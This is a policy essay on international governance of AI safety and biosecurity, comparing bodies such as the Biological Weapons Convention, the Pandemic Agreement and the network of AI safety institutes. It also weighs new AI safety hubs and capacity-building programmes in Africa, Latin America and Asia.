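The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired it, and the UK AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed. The people who drafted its chapters worked mostly at European and North American institutions, such as Oxford, Stanford and the Alan Turing Institute in London.

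The *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel has a much wider range of nationalities than its writing team. The UK government's page on the panel, updated in July 2025, describes nominees from the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. Brazil and Chile both nominated professors, while Australia's place was still empty. Panel members advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home, but they don't write the report, so counting them as authors would make the writing look more international than it was.

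The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with rules that limit concentration. No more than two of its 40 members can share a nationality or an employer. Members must therefore come from at least 20 countries, and the index of concentration by nationality can't exceed 0.05. But members may work outside their country of nationality, so a Nigerian member could work in California.

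The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American government had backed the first edition of Bengio's report, but he confirmed that it did not back the second. Scientists at American universities and companies can still contribute to both assessments, but without the government's support, neither the panel nor Bengio's team can count on American officials to use what they write.

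The panel presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is open to every UN member, unlike the network of institutes. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, says organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister observed that if a few places hold the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks. The dialogue can't make binding decisions. Its next meeting is planned for New York.

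### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biosecurity has a near-universal treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had 189 members in 2025. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel had done neither.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has four staff, or one for every 47 member states, who prepare meetings, collect reports from governments and help members carry out their obligations. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, in The Hague, has about 500 staff and sends inspectors to factories and laboratories.

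Members of the treaty are supposed to file a yearly report on matters such as their high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, but only a little over half do. Many member governments may not have anyone whose job is to fill in the forms, and nobody penalises them for not filing.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for decades to agree on a way to verify compliance. They spent more than six years on a draft protocol that would have required declarations and visits to facilities, until the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to detect violations and could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Both sides had a point. Verification is difficult because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small programme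 is easy to hide.

The concentration of laboratories probably made agreement harder. The United States has the most high-containment laboratories and a large drug industry, so it would have hosted many of the inspections. A country with no such laboratories could support inspections with almost no burden on itself.

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the convention and gave it until the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The deadline passed without agreement on any verification system.

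### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Poland. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, had already stopped taking part in the negotiations.

The members left the most contentious part, how to share pathogens and the benefits from research on them, for an annex. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it donated.

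Poorer countries have wanted firm legal guarantees that they will receive products such as vaccines, while governments with large drug industries have worried that strict terms would deter companies. Each group has something the other needs, because new pathogens can emerge anywhere but only some countries can mass-produce a vaccine.

The Pandemic Agreement can't open for signature until members adopt the annex, for which they set a target of May 2026. It then needs 60 ratifications. The WHO's tobacco treaty took about 17 months to get the 40 it needed. At that pace, the agreement wouldn't have entered into force before 2028, even with the annex adopted on time. It also won't bind American manufacturers through their own government unless the United States changes its position.

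### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have coordinated on screening largely without treaties. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

A few companies could agree on this quickly because they faced similar costs and risks. But a customer they refuse can try a supplier outside the consortium. The remaining 20 per cent of the market therefore matters out of proportion to its size, particularly if screening costs money and non-members can charge less.

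IBBIS, the Geneva nonprofit, tries to reach these suppliers. It began work in 2024, and it provides free screening software and helps develop international standards. Free software removes one reason not to screen, but IBBIS can't compel anyone to use it. National laws could require screening, but few of the countries in the Global BioLabs scorecards had such laws.

### Whether a few countries agree more easily

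The two fields have nearly opposite arrangements.

| | Biosecurity | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main international body | Biological Weapons Convention, 189 members | Network of institutes, 10 members |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Staff | Four at the support unit | National institutes, the British one with more than 100 technical staff |
| Ability to check for danger | No inspectors | Tests of models, mostly with companies' permission |
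| Important absence | United States, from the Pandemic Agreement | China, from the network |

When every member can block a decision, small groups can agree more easily. In a simple model where each of *n* governments has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.98ⁿ. That is 96 per cent for two governments, 82 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for 189.

Governments don't really decide independently, because they negotiate in regional and political blocs. If 189 countries behaved like ten blocs, the chance of agreement would again be 82 per cent. Some countries are also more likely to object than others, and those with the most capacity often have the most to lose. The United States, which unlike many countries has advanced laboratories, ended the talks on a verification protocol in 2001.

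The origin of the Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence that a few capable parties can move quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1971, and the treaty opened for signature eight months later. Most other countries joined after those two had settled its main terms.

Yet the Soviet Union then expanded its secret weapons programme, which included VECTOR from 1974. The two governments had agreed quickly, in part because they left out inspections. An American–Chinese deal on AI could have the same weakness if it named dangerous activities but gave neither country a way to check for them.

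Small groups are better suited than a meeting of 189 countries to exchanging secrets, such as how a model might help someone make a virus. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, which carries the partnership's text, adds that sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for openness about evaluation methods but would withhold test questions on biological or chemical weapons.

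### Who defines safety, and who trusts the result

Countries outside a small group can withhold what its members need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the WHO, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesian officials objected that the country supplied viruses freely but might be unable to afford the vaccine. The WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a framework linking the sharing of flu viruses to benefits such as vaccines.

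Indonesia's case supports the claim that countries are less willing to apply rules they regard as unfair. But Indonesia was a member of the WHO throughout, so it was objecting to the terms, not to being excluded. Wide membership doesn't ensure that countries apply an agreement either. Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, don't submit their yearly reports.

In AI, African critics object to what the agreements cover as well as to who negotiates them. Orembo distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or help with a biological attack, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that people can't appeal. A model could pass every test of dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms, because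 they depend on local courts, regulators and records that the tests don't cover.

The African Union's AI strategy reflects a similarly broad view. Okolo and Raji describe its four categories of risk: environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. An evaluation of whether a model can break into a computer network would cover few of these. Okolo adds that widely used benchmarks such as TruthfulQA rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture, so even tests of ordinary abilities may poorly predict how a model will perform elsewhere.

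Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety would include nearly all the harms on Orembo's list, so the dispute is mostly about priorities. The institutes can reasonably defend theirs on the grounds that few other public bodies can test whether a model would help with a biological weapon, whereas courts and regulators can deal with unfair lending. A pathogen made with a model's help could also reach countries that had no part in choosing the tests. Orembo accepts that such dangers are legitimate concerns, but replies that many countries lack the working courts and regulators that this division of labour assumes.

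The network's tests now partly address these concerns. The July 2025 exercise covered fraud and leaked data, and Kenya's institute wrote some of the tasks. But the agents used simulated tools, so the exercise couldn't show what happens when a bank or a ministry relies on the same model.

It is too early to know whether countries outside the network will apply its methods less. Its first guidance dates only from July 2026, and a government without a testing team can't apply it, whatever it thinks of the people who wrote it. Better evidence will come when the network's members declare a model safe and a government elsewhere has to decide whether to buy it. In Orembo's account of the UN panel's preliminary report, one system had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A health ministry whose patients speak that language would have good reason to want its own test, however thorough the members'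 tests had been.

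## Efforts to build capacity outside the hubs, and the case for and against them

A health ministry that wants to run its own tests of an AI system needs people who know how. Several programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America try to train or employ such people, and others do the same for biosafety. People in AI safety also debate whether to open new hubs more generally, including in rich cities such as Seattle and Denver that have plenty of engineers but few AI safety jobs.

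### The argument for new AI safety hubs

People who want more hubs usually have in mind shared offices like Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London, whose organisers try to build up AI safety work in their city. Besides Seattle and Denver, supporters have suggested hubs in Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal.

The most persuasive argument for building capacity outside the hubs concerns mid-career people. Many AI safety employers require staff to live near the office, or strongly prefer it. A recent graduate can move to Berkeley fairly easily, but an experienced security engineer in Denver may have a mortgage, children at school and a partner with a job there, so she may turn down work she believes is important. The same ties can stop someone from founding an organisation, because a founder who stays in Denver has few colleagues to test ideas on.

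Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about moving abroad, and personal relationships mattered to most of them, which fits this argument. But the survey doesn't show how many people would take a safety job if one opened nearby.

Supporters also expect more hubs to reduce groupthink. They say the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both.

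One proposal would send an experienced founder to a city for three to six months to set up a hub with a local person, who would own the project from the start and run it after the founder leaves. This has some precedent, since people from abroad helped start the hubs in Singapore and Lisbon. Candidate cities include Seoul, Jakarta and Kyiv. A directory of AI safety communities lists seven in Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands. It lists none in South Korea, although the government there has an AI safety institute, so a lack of listed communities doesn't always mean a lack of expertise.

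### Scarce organisers and empty desks

Supporters of new hubs acknowledge that few people can set one up well, and that most of those people could do something else valuable with their time. One critic of the proposal to send founders argues that an outsider lacks the local knowledge and contacts a hub needs, and that existing support programmes could advise local organisers instead.

A hub also needs users to justify a lease, but people may not start working on AI safety in a city until it has a hub. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by starting with a course or a regular meeting, which costs little and lets them see how many people turn up. Boston, which already has university groups and SecureBio, would be a safer choice for an office than a city where nobody has yet run a course.

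Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for the field than for any one applicant. Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing fast, but large funders can easily overlook a small new group.

The objection about agglomeration economies is that a new hub could draw people away from places where they would be more productive. As a rough guide, Moretti's main estimate implies that a researcher in a hub of 10 people would produce about 19 per cent less than one among the 223 Bay Area technical staff in McAleese's larger entries. The new hub would still increase the field's total output if no more than seven of its 10 members would otherwise have moved to the Bay Area. With the largest elasticity that Wiebe found, 0.1432, that limit falls to five.

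Both estimates are based on data about inventors and don't establish cause and effect, so the limits are only rough. They also leave out the organisers' time. Still, they suggest that a hub for people who can't move is a good idea even if proximity matters quite a lot. A hub that mostly attracts people who were about to leave for Berkeley is much harder to justify.

### Zollman's model of scientists who share results

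The groupthink argument depends on the assumption that a field can learn more reliably when its members hear less from one another. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to show how this could happen even if every scientist reasons well.

Suppose four medical researchers can each work on an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two test the new one.

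The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both experiments come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies a researcher's odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. If she sees both results, her odds fall to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. She gives up on the new treatment, and so does the other researcher who was testing it. Everyone then works on the old treatment, which provides no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

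If she had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56 per cent and run another experiment. That experiment might have corrected the error, and she could then have told the others.

Zollman simulated larger groups of researchers with random starting beliefs. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of their two neighbours. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. A third, the wheel, was a ring with one member whose results everyone could see. Each simulation ended when all the researchers had abandoned the new method or all were more than 99.99 per cent sure it was better.

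The ring found the better method most often and the fully connected group least often, with the wheel in between. The fully connected group was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. Some contact is still necessary, because otherwise a researcher who finds the better method can't convince the rest.

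### When sharing less stops helping

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the benefit was limited to hard problems. In the original simulations, the old method worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. With a difference this small, about 46 per cent of experiments on the new method point the wrong way. If the new method works 53 per cent of the time, only about 3 per cent do.

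In groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and to effectively zero at 53 per cent. Larger groups gained little from the ring even on the original problem. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12 per cent of simulations and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

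Sharing less therefore helps mainly when a few researchers with little data compare two very similar methods. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a real community usually can't tell in advance whether it is in that position, because that depends on how much better one method is, which is what the community is trying to find out. They recommend recruiting more researchers, collecting more data, or having some people test methods they don't currently favour.

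Changing the researchers' behaviour can reverse the result. In other studies that Rosenstock and colleagues review, more connected groups did better when members sometimes tried the less promising option, or when some members were trying to push the group towards a particular answer. The second case could matter in AI safety, where some researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the results.

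Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is. He also cites experiments in which groups searching for good solutions to a problem sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work. These experiments are better evidence than simulations alone, but laboratory groups are small and their tasks have known answers.

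### What the model implies for hubs

Sharing less may well help with some problems in AI safety, because it is often hard to tell which of two methods for making a model safer is better, and only a few teams may be working on each. But connection in Zollman's model depends on who sees whose results, regardless of where they live. A group in Lisbon that reads the same preprints and forums as groups in Berkeley is, in the model's terms, about as well connected as they are. Opening an office in Lisbon would limit only the informal conversations that don't reach the internet.

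The more reliable finding is that a group benefits if its members disagree for a while before settling on an answer. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that sparse networks are one of several ways to achieve this. Another is for individuals to change their behavior slowly. A funder in San Francisco could get much the same benefit by paying a Berkeley team to keep testing an unfashionable idea, without opening an office elsewhere.

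Disagreement can also last too long. Zollman (2009) found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that researchers who both share little and start with extreme beliefs may never agree. A new hub with strong founding convictions and little contact with other hubs could have this problem. A long delay in reaching agreement would be harmful if AI transforms society as soon as Coefficient Giving thinks it could.

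Reducing groupthink is therefore a weaker reason to open a hub than giving work to people who can't move. A hub is more likely to widen the field's ideas if its members bring different questions or information. At the launch of a new AI network in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of such information. People in some places describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot could miss the emergency. A fluent speaker would think to test for that phrase, but a team in London probably wouldn't.

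### African programmes and the Global South network

Whether a programme outside the hubs has succeeded depends partly on its purpose. If someone trains in Nairobi and then joins METR in Berkeley, the field gains a researcher, but the Kenyan government still has no local expert to consult. If the purpose is resilience, it matters whether the programme creates local jobs that outlast its first grant.

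The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi in February 2026, brings together 15 organisations. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance, which works mainly on Africa. Not every member is from the Global South, since one is the AI lab of Cognizant, an American company. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year:

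- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- evaluations of AI tools for health workers

These were plans at the launch. The network could help organisations share methods and speak together at international meetings, but most of the people doing the work were already employed by its members, so the number of members doesn't measure new capacity. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate rather than compete. Small organisations that join all of them could spend much of their time in meetings.

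The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has a clearer institutional base. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance lead it, and Canadian and British government agencies fund it through a multi-year grant. According to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the hub covers technical safety and protection against attackers, and plans academic programmes and professional training. In one project, it is working with community organisations to record how AI harms women and girls.

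The centre had 13 staff in 2025 and 2026, about half as many as McAleese counts at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. It says its courses have trained more than 150 people. Its free online course drew more than 1,000 registrants, although the first class was meant for 200. This shows strong demand, but many registrants may not finish the course or find a job in the field. The centre's staff also received 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts, which is better evidence of local influence.

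The centre's main weakness is its funding. The same Canadian and British agencies pay for the hub and for both of the centre's flagship projects, a research observatory on AI in Africa and an index that compares countries' AI policies. A cut in either country's aid budget could affect all three at once, a common-cause failure like those described earlier. South African universities host some of the courses, so the teaching is more likely than the research to survive such a cut.

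The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who work on AI safety and governance. The grant that Tallinn's fund recommended for it in 2025 could probably pay several researchers in Kenya for a year or more. But to show whether those researchers find permanent work in Nairobi after the grant runs out, the programme would need to report where its former fellows work a few years later.

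### Latin America's training programmes and missing employers

Latin America is the clearest example of training without enough local jobs. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which grew up around the University of Buenos Aires, is probably the region's largest community in the field, with a couple of hundred members. It offers courses, weekly workshops, and a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor. Members have published research on topics like monitoring a model's written reasoning, but they do much of it at weekend research sprints, without a laboratory's computing power or steady funding.

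Two other well-known programmes have closed: the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at a university in Mexico City. The region also has few senior people to supervise newcomers, because its oldest efforts date only from 2022. Researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru who work at policy and research organisations help the field and sometimes raise the region's concerns there, but their jobs are abroad.

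A career adviser could reasonably tell a young researcher in Chile to leave. Most of the best jobs are in the United States, Britain, China or the European Union, and someone who learns the work there may do more good than someone who stays in Santiago without a supervisor. But if every adviser says this, Santiago will continue to lack people who can train new researchers.

Foreign philanthropists provide most of the money for AI safety in Latin America. Open Philanthropy has probably given about $800,000 to build the field there, roughly a hundredth of what Redwood Research is to receive over two years. Outreach in several countries was cancelled because FTX collapsed. National science agencies fund plenty of AI research but seem to have no budget specifically for safety.

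University research may last longer. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese that checks whether a model refuses hateful requests. The team found that refusals can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. Brazilian universities already employ many language-technology researchers, so funders could add safety work to existing posts more cheaply than they could start an independent laboratory.

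No Latin American government seemed to have a working AI safety institute by mid-2026. Brazil had said it would create one, and two Brazilian research organisations had proposed a body to test and advise on AI systems without regulating them. Either institution could employ graduates of the Buenos Aires and Brazilian programmes if it had a regular public budget.

### India and Singapore

Domestic institutions do much of the work in India and Singapore, an advantage that most of these places lack. Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI in Madras is part of a large public university, which can keep professors on when a project ends. India has 22 official languages, and an official from its national AI programme complained at the launch in New Delhi that most tests of AI models are in English. The Indian government therefore has its own reasons to pay for this expertise. Its hub-and-spoke institute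 could spread the money among several universities, although a partner with a small share might hire only temporary staff.

Singapore is the most convincing case of lasting capacity outside the older hubs. Its government built the national safety institute on a university research centre it already funded, and the institute has since led international tests and run the models itself. The country's shared office for AI safety came later and could draw on a strong university and a government that wanted the work.

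Few countries could easily copy Singapore, which is rich and attracts foreign researchers. That makes it more like an emerging hub than a model for poor countries. Its example does suggest that public money and a permanent host matter more than a large membership.

### Biosafety centres and training

Biosafety programmes can more easily create lasting jobs, because every high-containment laboratory needs someone to keep it safe. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, runs a continent-wide biosafety and biosecurity initiative. It has set up working groups in five regions and centres of excellence in South Africa, Tanzania and Senegal. Mulakoli and colleagues credit the initiative with improving coordination, training and readiness for emergencies. But they report that many African countries still lack trained biosafety officers,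 secure inventories of pathogens and national systems for certifying staff.

The brief account of the initiative doesn't include the number of jobs created or where its trainees now work. Two of the three centres are in countries that already had some of the continent's strongest laboratories, so the initiative partly repeats the pattern of hubs on a smaller scale. That may still be sensible, because a country with few experts can get help faster from Dakar than from Atlanta, and a centre needs experienced people to teach.

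The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) certifies individuals in skills such as managing biological risks. A certificate can help people prove their ability to local employers who have no specialist to judge it, but it can also help them get jobs abroad. Counting certificate holders by country of residence several years after the exam would show which happens more often.

IFBA's *Addressing the Global Shortage of Biosafety & Biosecurity Professionals through Education* (2022) describes a more ambitious effort to create a profession. Biosafety staff usually learn on the job, and few students know the career exists. With Canadian money, IFBA and Masinde Muliro University in western Kenya designed a four-year undergraduate degree in biosafety and biosecurity. Students would take ordinary microbiology courses for two years, then specialise and gain laboratory experience.

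In August 2022 the degree still needed approval from the university's senate and the national education regulator. Even if the first students started in 2023, they would not finish until around the end of 2026 or in 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme by its graduates' careers. Organisations across East Africa told the university they would benefit from hiring such graduates, though this does not commit them to hiring any.

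Regulation could create the missing demand. International guidance already calls for each organisation that handles dangerous biological material to appoint a competent person to advise on safety. If Kenya required this by law and inspected laboratories, employers would need the graduates. Without such rules, a poorly funded laboratory may leave the post empty, and its best candidates may move to a country that pays for such posts. Most African countries with BSL-3 laboratories lack biosafety rules, and this is therefore a problem for training programmes too.

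Southeast Asia has improved its laboratories and its lists of controlled pathogens, but unevenly. According to Mulakoli and colleagues, leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, recognise that differences between members' laws and skills create risks for the whole region. Experts have called for common safety rules, cross-border links between laboratories, and joint training. Singapore has hosted regional discussions on medical supplies, laboratory security and the use of AI in biology. These discussions give officials in Jakarta or Hanoi emergency contacts abroad, but joint training can't replace inspectors employed by their own governments.
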